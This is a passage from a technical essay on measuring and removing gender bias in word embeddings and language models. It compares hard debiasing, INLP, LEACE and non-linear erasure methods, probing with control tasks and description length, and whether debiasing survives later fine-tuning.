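The dilemma arises only if the model is descriptively accurate. Deery and Bailey discuss the objection that web text underrepresents marginalised people, so a model may be wrong about how most people speak. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training exaggerates gender stereotypes, which is another reason not to treat everything in the vectors as knowledge.

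### Proxies and human self-control

Caliskan and colleagues also argue that prejudice can return through proxies, other features that reveal the same information. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives the same warning, using "fairness through blindness" in the more usual sense of a predictor that isn't given a person's race or gender. But Bolukbasi and colleagues went beyond withholding an attribute and also tried to remove indirect bias, as the draft acknowledges. Proxies are a problem for the alternative too, because an instruction not to use gender is hard to enforce when a person's hobbies or degree reveal it.

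The positive half of the argument is an analogy with people, who can learn that "prejudice is bad" and choose to act fairly despite their implicit associations. The draft cites as evidence a 2016 report by Lee, in which people's Implicit Association Test scores did not predict how well they cooperated with others in a laboratory.

The draft's other evidence about people suggests the opposite. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent US employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. GloVe associates those European American names with pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, and Caliskan and colleagues present this as support for the idea that implicit bias influenced the employers. The employers presumably knew that discrimination was wrong, but the gap still occurred.

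Deery and Bailey's example of controlling human bias is the orchestra that auditions violinists behind a screen. But the screen stops the jury from finding out the player's gender rather than helping it act well on what it knows, so it is closer to blindness than to awareness.

### What the *Science* version kept

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) kept the association tests and both factual correlations from the earlier draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, but left out the section on blindness, the claim that bias is meaning and the contrast between applicants and old advertisements. They describe the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues as complementary to their own. Bryson later added a note to the blog post in which she had announced the draft. She called the *Science* article more accurate and wrote that they were all "slightly mortified by bits of" the draft, but didn't specify which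 bits.

The article still distinguishes perception from action. It calls biases "stereotyped" if they come from parts of a culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and uses "prejudiced" only for actions based on them. For uses such as résumé screening, it recommends "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior", either through mathematical definitions of non-discrimination or through a separate module with rules of conduct. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* (2017), Narayanan still advised against "trying to sanitize or eliminate" biases.

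### Who would govern the action?

A bare embedding has no action stage for such rules. When a search engine ranks pages by cosine similarity, the similarity directly determines the ranking. The draft gives the example of a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is according to the vectors, and so would rate a review higher if an actor had a European American name. Preventing this while keeping the vectors requires an extra component. The draft offers no design for one, only a long-term research programme with cognitive scientists and ethicists. For now, it suggests choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible, but that would change the system's perception, just as debiasing does.

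Bryson later gave two examples of what the extra component might do. In *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True* (2017), she points to phones that predict the next word from ordinary usage but won't help complete certain offensive words. In *faq for our semantics paper* (2017), she imagines a filter that changes "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie" to "their tie". Both work because the problem is visible in a single output, but you can't tell from a single decision that a classifier recognises fewer female surgeons than male ones. To correct that, a rule has to compare results for many women and men, so the system needs to know which people are women and which are men. Awareness is better than blindness here, and there is later evidence from language models that less awareness of race can mean more bias.

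In July 2016, before the draft appeared, Bryson asked whether technology companies should be setting new norms for language and whether the law would regulate them. She worried that debiased systems would become a source of "injected subliminal cultural change". But someone also has to write the rules for outputs, just as someone has to choose the edits to vectors. In her view, the advantage of rules is that people can inspect them, although people can also inspect a published list of neutralised words.

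Ben Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, read the draft as a proposal to debias vectors when they are used rather than when they are distributed. He agreed that biased vectors are sometimes useful, but thought that in most cases nobody would get round to debiasing them later. He wrote that it doesn't take a professional ethicist to see that a job recommendation engine needs debiasing, and that telling engineers to consult one first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing.

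How much this matters depends on who uses the vectors. Lechner and colleagues show that extra information never hurts someone who wants a fair rule, because they can ignore it, and never limits someone who wants to discriminate. For a developer who only wants accuracy, probably the most common case, the same information can make decisions fairer or less fair, depending on what other information the system has. Caliskan and colleagues' proposal suits users who want a fair rule, while Schmidt worried about developers who don't think about fairness.

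Machine translation has since provided a small test of governing the output. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", and in 2016 Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire" into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." In 2018 Google began to offer both pronouns for such sentences, but the new rule covered isolated sentences. When Deery and Bailey translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, the result called the brother "she". To translate this correctly, the system also had to use what it had learned about the word "brother" to override its association between nurses and women.

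## Whether the information is removed or hidden

Gonen and Goldberg argue that debiasing leaves most of the gender information in the vectors, although both sides of the dispute about blindness largely assumed that it was removed. In their view, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues works perfectly along the gender direction, but that direction is only an indicator of the bias. Most words keep nearly the same neighbours, so supposedly neutral words still cluster into the old male and female groups. If they are right, projection preserves much of the knowledge that Caliskan and colleagues wanted to keep, but it also leaves plenty of stereotypes for a classifier to learn.

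### The old bias in the new vectors

Gonen and Goldberg tested the debiased word2vec embedding released by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and GN-GloVe, released by Zhao and colleagues (2018). Zhao and colleagues trained GN-GloVe from scratch with an extra term that pushes gender into the last coordinate, so that users can delete that coordinate. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition. They defined a word's "original bias" as its projection on the gender direction in the ordinary vectors.

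The clustering test used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by similarity, without any gender labels. The neighbour test correlated each word's original bias with the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally been male or female. The last row of the table shows the classifier test described earlier, with results for GN-GloVe added.

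| Test | Hard debiasing, before | Hard debiasing, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier recovers original gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Every figure fell, so debiasing had some effect beyond the gender direction, but a small one. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of the WEAT tests using first names instead of words like "she", which the debiasing methods handle well. In both embeddings, female names still had statistically significant associations with family and the arts, and male names with careers, maths and science.

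### Why "nurse" stays next to "receptionist"

The three-coordinate embedding from the explanation of hard debiasing shows how this happens. Add "receptionist" at $(-0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, which leans even more female than "nurse", and neutralise it like the others:

| Word | Original | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1,\,0)$ |
| receptionist | $(-0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1,\,0)$ |
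| engineer | $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ | $(0,\,0,\,1)$ |

Removing the gender coordinate raises the similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" from 0.96 to 1. (They coincide only because the example has so few coordinates.) "Engineer" is still far from both. A classifier trained on "nurse" as a female word and "engineer" as a male one can still label "receptionist" female, by subtracting the third coordinate from the second and calling positive results female. This works because the two remaining coordinates still separate stereotypically female jobs from stereotypically male ones.

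The measure of indirect bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed does not catch this. For "nurse" and "receptionist" it gives

$$\beta=\frac{0.96-1}{0.96}\approx-0.04$$

so by that measure gender contributes nothing to their similarity, because none of it disappears with the gender component. Gonen and Goldberg also point out that the 2016 work described indirect bias without offering a method aimed at it.

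Gonen and Goldberg's tests also have a weakness, because a classifier can tell some of the words apart by topic. The most female words on their list include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones include "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". Few people would want an embedding that removed these differences in topic. High accuracy therefore shows that a word's remaining meaning predicts its old gender score, but not that each such prediction is a stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg worry about how a system could use the pattern. For example, a résumé classifier trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men could learn to score words from one cluster higher than words from the other, even if no résumé contains a gendered word.

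### Removing every direction that a linear classifier can find

A year later, a team that included Gonen and Goldberg proposed a more thorough method. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing gender directions by hand and let classifiers look for them. Their goal was linear guarding, which means that no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors better than by always guessing the most common label. The method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

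1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its decision depends on each vector $x$ only through the dot product $w\cdot x$, where $w$ holds the learned weights.
2. Remove the component along $w$ from every vector, which makes $w\cdot x$ zero for all of them and the classifier useless:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-\frac{w\cdot x}{|w|^2}\,w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

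Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove at most $n$ dimensions when the property has two values. The rounds combine into one projection matrix, which a developer can apply to any new vector.

In the small example, the first round might remove the gender coordinate. The next classifier then finds $w=(0,\,1,\,-1)$, and removing that direction moves all three words to $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. This erases the difference between the female and male words, along with the difference between medicine and technology. A real embedding has hundreds of coordinates and loses much less, but it still loses some meaning wherever meaning correlates with gender.

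Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters disappeared, and the three WEAT tests with names were no longer significant. A linear classifier scored 54.4% after removing ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "she" and "he".

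Some of the bias remained. A small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover a word's gender with 85.0% accuracy, but the non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used against hard debiasing did no better than chance. Whether the gender information appears to be gone therefore depends on the choice of non-linear probe. A profession's neighbours also still reflected its original bias, though the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

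INLP's many rounds may not be necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable linear guarding with a single projection based on the group means, which changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did. Most of INLP's effects appeared after it had achieved linear guarding, which the paper takes as a sign that the extra rounds don't remove subtler forms of bias.

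### INLP on the occupation task

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They represented each biography in three ways, removed gender with 100 to 300 linear classifiers, and trained an occupation classifier on the result. To summarise the gaps in true positive rate, they took the root mean square over the 28 occupations, which gives large gaps extra weight:

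$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y}\mathrm{Gap}_y^{\,2}}$$

The last two columns show how closely the gaps follow the share of women in each occupation.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 | 0.894 | 0.670 |
| Summed word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.896 | 0.425 |
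| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 | 0.883 | 0.470 |

With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap, and accuracy fell by almost six points. Linear guarding therefore changed the model's decisions but did not close the gap. The change was larger than De-Arteaga and colleagues achieved by deleting names and pronouns from the text, even though INLP left every "he" and "she" in place. Their correlation was still 0.71 with word vectors, against 0.425 with INLP.

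The method also works less reliably for race than for gender. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, applied INLP to BERT and two smaller relatives and measured how often the models preferred stereotyped sentences. Using it against gender bias lowered the combined bias score, but using it against racial bias did not, and made the models less accurate.

### LEACE and the condition of equal means

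INLP finds its directions by trial and error. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about group membership from the vectors if and only if the average vector is the same for every group. For gender, the average of the women's vectors must equal the average of the men's.

A linear classifier gives each vector a score $b+w\cdot x$, so its average score for women is $b+w\cdot\mu_{\text{women}}$, where $\mu_{\text{women}}$ is their mean vector. If the two groups have the same mean vector, they also have the same average score, whatever $w$ is. The usual training losses are convex, so giving everyone in a group the group's average score never raises the average loss. The classifier therefore can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) can use the difference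 to beat a constant guess.

LEACE is the smallest edit that makes the means equal, where "smallest" refers to the average squared distance that vectors move. It has three steps. First, whiten the vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. Then remove the direction in which the group means differ, and finally undo the whitening. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix (which records how the coordinates vary together), the formula for two groups comes down to

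$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction acts as a gender score, and the edit moves each vector along $\delta$ in proportion to its score. The two groups' average scores differ by exactly 1, so the edit subtracts $\delta$ from the difference between their means, leaving zero.

This removes one dimension for gender. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech from BERT. INLP removed 360 in twenty rounds, and a probe could still predict parts of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

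The guarantee applies only to the data used to compute the means, so new data may deviate slightly. It also covers only averages. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every woman, −1 for half the men and +1 for the other half. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a probe that can square the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Even a simple cut-off at 0.5 would classify 75% of an evenly mixed group correctly, although training with a convex loss would not produce that cut-off.

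### Equal overall, different within each occupation

On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the root-mean-square gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. Refitting reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the edited vectors across the dataset as a whole.

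He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, offer a likely explanation. They distinguish guarding a property across everyone from guarding it among people with the same task label, and prove that a useful representation usually can't do both. Take only nurses and surgeons, and suppose that within each occupation women and men have the same mean vector, $m_{\text{nurse}}$ or $m_{\text{surgeon}}$. If $\pi_{\text{women}}$ and $\pi_{\text{men}}$ are the shares of women and men who are nurses, the overall means differ by

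$$\mu_{\text{women}}-\mu_{\text{men}}=(\pi_{\text{women}}-\pi_{\text{men}})\,(m_{\text{nurse}}-m_{\text{surgeon}})$$

If women and men had the same mean embedding within each occupation, their overall means would be equal only when the same share of each group were nurses, or when nurses and surgeons had the same mean. In the second case, a linear classifier couldn't tell the occupations apart. LEACE makes the overall means equal, so if the shares differ and the occupations remain linearly distinguishable, it must leave a difference between women and men in at least one occupation. A refitted classifier can turn that difference into a gap in true positive rates, which compare women and men within an occupation.

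Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated part of this in the biography experiment, where they trained each of INLP's gender classifiers on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. This probably helps explain why their gap stayed low in a newly trained classifier, though they also removed far more dimensions. The drawback, by the same equation, is that gender stays partly predictable across the whole dataset, because it correlates with occupation.

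He and colleagues tested their theory on images, where the same algebra applies. In all four general-purpose image models they tried, they could still detect the attribute LEACE was meant to erase among pictures with the same task label. On chest X-rays, a version of LEACE that equalises means within each label recovered most of the lost accuracy. Whether to guard gender overall or within occupations depends on which kind of unfairness matters, and this decision can affect the result more than the choice of algorithm.

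### What a probe can and cannot prove

LEACE comes with a theorem, but most claims that a method removed gender or merely hid it depend on whether a probe could still predict gender from the vectors. A probe may succeed by memorising its training data, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assign each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are unrelated to meaning, the probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe scores high on both, its success reveals little about the vectors.

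Gonen and Goldberg tested their classifier on words it had not seen in training, so memorisation can't explain its 88.9% accuracy. With random labels, it would have scored about 50% on those words. The classifier therefore relied on real regularities in the vectors, though some of these are topics such as clothing and sport.

Accuracy also conceals how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Imagine that two people have the same vectors, but only one of them knows the gender labels and has to send them to the other in as short a message as possible. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next block, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at positions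 $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe, trained on the first $t_i$ examples, gives to the correct labels of the next block. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half of them female. Without useful vectors, the message takes 1,000 bits. If the probe is 99% sure of each correct answer after seeing 10 labels, the message takes about 24 bits. If it needs 500 labels to become that good, the message takes about 507 bits, although the final accuracy is the same. This is the measure of extractability that Orgad and colleagues use.

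The two ways of scoring a probe can disagree about which method erased more. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compared their method LEOPARD with an older one called FaRM on BERT vectors of the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. A non-linear probe reached 58.8% after FaRM and 54.1% after a strong setting of LEOPARD, so by accuracy LEOPARD erased more. But the description length was 237 kilobits after FaRM and 194 after LEOPARD, which favours FaRM. (It was 2.7 before any erasure.)

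A failed probe proves even less, since a different architecture or more training data might succeed, as when a small network recovered 85.0% after INLP. Anyone claiming that a method removed gender should therefore name the probes that failed and describe their training data.

### Erasing gender from non-linear probes

In 2025 Saillenfest and Lemberger still called non-linear erasure "largely an open problem". Their method first applies a form of LEACE, then looks for a projection that makes the entire distributions of women's and men's vectors match, not just their means. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

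Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods with several non-linear probes and reported the result from the most successful probe. In the two main comparisons on BERT, even the best earlier method left gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Their method, Obliviator, changes the vectors step by step to reduce a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent. Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to about chance, but occupation accuracy also fell considerably.

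Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, have since reduced that cost. They train an encoder $e$ that turns each vector $x$ into a new vector, and a decoder $d$ that has to rebuild $x$ from the new vector and the person's gender $c$. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x_i-d(e(x_i),c_i)\big|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}\big(e(X),C\big)$$

The first term makes the encoder keep whatever information the decoder needs. The decoder receives gender separately, so the encoder doesn't have to store it, and the second term penalises any gender information left in the new vectors. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of that information.

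These are the results for BERT on the biographies. The last three rows come from Simai and colleagues and are approximate.

| Method | Gender accuracy of the probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | 56% | 61% |
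| Simai and colleagues | 56% | 74% |

Each team trained its own probes, so small differences between rows from different teams mean little. The jump to 74% is large enough to matter. On vectors from a small LLaMA model, Simai and colleagues kept 81% occupation accuracy, but their probe still identified gender 63% of the time, so erasure was less complete there.

Simai and colleagues' theorem covers every kind of non-linear probe, but only if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly, the new vectors are exactly independent of gender, and everything else in the original vectors is unrelated to gender. Real training doesn't guarantee either of the first two conditions, and the biographies violate the third because occupation and gender are related. The near-chance probe results are therefore evidence that the gender information was removed, but not proof. Simai and colleagues also warn that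 incomplete erasure can give "a false sense of protection" and that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

### What perfect erasure has to cost

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable whenever the erased property is related to the task. Suppose that 10% of women and 1% of men are nurses. If the vectors are independent of gender, any classifier that uses only those vectors must label the same share of women and men as nurses. Whatever that share is, the classifier's error rates for women and men add up to at least 9 percentage points.

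INLP lowers a classifier's accuracy more when the attribute it erases is correlated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell happy from sad tweets and used INLP to erase the writer's race from the tweets' representations, with dialect as a stand-in for race. When both dialects were equally common in happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Part of the lost accuracy had come from guessing the mood from the dialect.

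But much of the loss in earlier experiments was avoidable. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced accuracy less on vectors from LLaMA and DeepSeek than on BERT's. When it used occupation labels, it fully erased gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off can reflect how a particular model mixes gender with occupation, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world. The gain from 56% to 74% on the same BERT vectors supports this conclusion, since only the method changed.

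*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a general upper bound. Let $X$ be the original vector, $A$ the attribute and $Z$ the erased vector, which the eraser computes from $X$ alone. The mutual information $I(Z;X)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $X$, and the entropy $H(X\mid A)$ is the number of bits needed to identify $X$ once $A$ is known. If erasure is perfect, $I(Z;A)=0$, and

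$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;A)+I(Z;X\mid A)=I(Z;X\mid A)\le H(X\mid A)$$

Suppose there are four equally common vectors, two that occur only for women and two only for men. Identifying a vector takes two bits, and one of those bits is gender, so an eraser can keep at most one bit. It can keep that bit by merging each of the women's vectors with a different one of the men's. In the cases the paper studies, an eraser can keep the maximum possible information when the vectors in each group have the same list of frequencies, even if the vectors themselves differ. Otherwise, perfect erasure is still possible, but the paper's method keeps less than that maximum.

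The bound is measured in bits, regardless of what they mean. In the example, an eraser keeps exactly one bit whether it merges a female nurse with a male nurse or with a male mechanic, but only the first merge is useful for predicting occupations. Reaching the bound requires knowing how common every vector is in each group, which researchers can only estimate for real embeddings. With GloVe, the paper's method hid gender better than INLP, LEACE and several non-linear methods, and kept about as much of the original vectors as the non-linear methods did.

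Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a property from all non-linear probes without damaging the other information in the vectors. The exception would be if someone knew in detail how the data was generated. They reason that vectors could in principle contain gender in encrypted form. An eraser would have to find the information before removing it, which would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Nobody has shown that language models store gender this way, but Belrose and colleagues raise the possibility that a model trained under linear erasure would learn to encode it non-linearly.

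## Whether decisions follow when a model is trained on debiased representations

Most developers train a model on top of downloaded vectors, using examples from their own task, and this training can restore the gender information that debiasing removed. When Belrose and colleagues refitted an occupation classifier on vectors edited with LEACE, about two-thirds of the reduction in the gender gap disappeared. Results like this support the sceptical view that the last round of training determines how a system behaves, so anyone who wants fairer decisions should work on the task data. If that is right, correcting an embedding once for every later use, as Bolukbasi and colleagues hoped to do, achieves little.

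### What later training can undo

Developers commonly build on a trained model in one of two ways. They can freeze it, leaving its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and training only a new classification layer on the vectors it produces. Or they can fine-tune it, training the model further along with the new layer.

Take a frozen model first. A linear classification layer gives each vector $x$ the score $w\cdot x$. Suppose an engineer debiases the vectors with an invertible matrix $T$, so that the layer now receives $Tx$. Then

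$$w\cdot x=\big((T^{-1})^{\top}w\big)\cdot(Tx)$$

Soft debiasing is invertible, ignoring the final rescaling to length 1, so for every layer on the original vectors there is a layer on the edited ones that makes exactly the same decisions. If the edit halves the gender coordinate, for instance, a new layer can double its weight on that coordinate. Training often penalises large weights, though, so a shrunken coordinate may still count for somewhat less. A projection isn't invertible, so it rules out some layers, but a new layer can still use whatever correlates with gender in the remaining coordinates.

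Bias can return even more easily during fine-tuning, because the model processes the original text again at every step. If a biography contains the word "she", training can put gender back into the hidden states after an engineer has erased it. But this only happens if gender helps with the task, which depends on the training data.

### Raising and lowering bias in word embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether debiasing an embedding makes the systems built on it fairer. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this, although they counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

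The researchers trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences. They both reduced and increased the bias to get a wide range of values, using two methods. The first changed the text before training. They dropped some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to reduce bias, or sentences that went against the stereotype to increase it, and never removed more than 5% of the text. The second method, Attract-Repel, changed the finished vectors. To reduce bias, it moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and "he" towards it, and to increase bias it did the reverse. The researchers avoided projection because they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting decisions, and because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves most words with the same neighbours.

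The researchers then froze each embedding and used it in a system for one of two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, working out what a pronoun refers to. They tested this with WinoBias, which has pairs of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" and the same sentence with "she". A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For both tasks, the researchers compared groups on recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct).

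WEAT and task bias had no consistent relationship across tasks, languages and embeddings. The clearest link was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, but there was no correlation with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when the vectors were edited and negative when the text was edited. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation for gender.

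It makes sense that coreference showed the clearest link, because WinoBias and WEAT both use common career words. Moving "she" closer to "physician" helps the system connect the two. Hate speech has no such connection to careers. WEAT also had problems in Spanish, where words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Most nouns on the existing Spanish lists for both science and art were feminine, such as "ciencia" and "escultura", so the researchers had to write new lists.

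These results show that WEAT is a poor predictor of what a system will do, but embeddings still seem to influence its decisions. Before any debiasing, English systems with fastText were 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while those with word2vec were 4 points less precise on hate speech against men. WEAT could not predict this difference.

### Fine-tuning a debiased language model

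Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) extended the question to language models in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Their "bias transfer hypothesis" is the idea that stereotypes from a model's initial training (pre-training) carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

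For the biographies, they measured bias before fine-tuning by how much more probability the model assigned to "she is a nurse" than to "he is a nurse", after adjusting for its general preference for either pronoun. This measure is intrinsic only in a looser sense, because it uses the model's word probabilities rather than its vectors. They then used SentDebias, a projection method, to remove gender from the model's embeddings, at up to 50 times the normal strength. In other runs they added random noise or replaced all the weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pre-training.

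Debiasing made little difference to occupation predictions. After SentDebias, the model's chance of recognising a surgeon was still 1.3 times as high for men as for women. Even at the highest strength, the model's biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the original model. A version trained only on biographies, without pre-training, was less accurate (80.4% against 86.3%), but its biases still had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pre-trained model.

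Bias before and after fine-tuning did correlate across occupations, at 0.43. To find out why, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression that comes down to

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{she},y}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{he},y}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 b_y+\beta_2\pi_y+\dots$$

where $b_y$ is the bias before fine-tuning for occupation $y$, and $\pi_y$ is the share of women among the training biographies for that occupation. A 10% increase in women's share went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates. Reducing $b_y$ by as much as debiasing had reduced it for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. The correlation of 0.43 seems to exist mainly because the web text used for pre-training and the biographies contain the same stereotypes.

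The results were different for toxicity detection. Comments that mention gay people are often abusive, so a model may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. Steed and colleagues removed every mention of such identity terms from the training comments. In a model without pre-training, this erased the original pattern of bias, and the correlation with that pattern fell to 0.09. With pre-training, the correlation was still 0.93, and the model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa, the pre-trained model, had learned the association from web text. If so, training on the edited comments did not correct it, because the word no longer appeared in them.

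One response is to clean the text used for pre-training. Trhlik and colleagues trained a small model from scratch after adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. The copies made the text about 59% longer and clearly lowered the model's bias scores. Duplicating the same number of random sentences lowered them only slightly. But the scores measure which of two sentences the model prefers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier built on the model would treat people more equally.

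### Debiasing that survives fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, got more encouraging results with a different kind of debiasing. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with an extra training goal that discouraged bias. Then they replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset without further debiasing.

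For hate speech, the extra goal was a penalty on relying on words like "Muslim". To see how much the model relies on a word, the researchers delete it and measure how far the prediction changes. If $\phi(w,x)$ is this change for word $w$ in text $x$, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, training minimises

$$\ell+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w,x)^2$$

where the sum covers the identity words in the text and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For gender they used adversarial training instead. A second classifier tries to predict gender from the hidden states, and the model learns to make it fail.

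The table shows what remained after the second round of fine-tuning. The middle column is a control with no extra goal in the first round.

| Second task and measure | No first round | Ordinary first round | Debiased first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab: differences in false alarms between groups | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront: the same | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxic tweets: share of African American English tweets not flagged | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
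| Coreference: gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

In the first two rows, most of the improvement came from the additional training rather than the debiasing, and the remaining difference for Gab is within the variation between runs. Debiasing worked most clearly in an easier test, where both rounds of training used halves of the same Gab dataset. In that test, the ordinary first round gave 17.7 and the debiased one gave 10.0. For gender, training on biographies in the first round did harm, and debiasing made up for only part of it.

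Applying the penalty directly during training on Gab gave 4.2, far better than any result carried over from an earlier round. Jin and colleagues present their approach as an easier alternative for developers who can't debias each task themselves.

Freezing the debiased model to protect what it had learned reduced bias on Gab but increased it on the other two datasets tested. The proposed explanation is that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so the system falls back on simple cues. With normal fine-tuning, the model's reliance on identity words stayed low throughout, and at the start the new task hardly pushed it to change. The first round of training had apparently taught the model to recognise hate speech without those words, so it didn't need them for the new task. SentDebias only subtracts from the representations and doesn't teach the model another way to do the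 task, which probably explains why its effects disappeared in fine-tuning.

### Changing the decisions while the vectors stay the same

Orgad and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, changing the task data to make decisions fairer and then examining the vectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the biographies: the original data; an oversampled version, which repeats biographies of the less common gender in each occupation until the numbers are equal; a subsampled version, which drops biographies of the more common gender until the numbers are equal; and a scrubbed version, which deletes first names and words like "she" and "husband".

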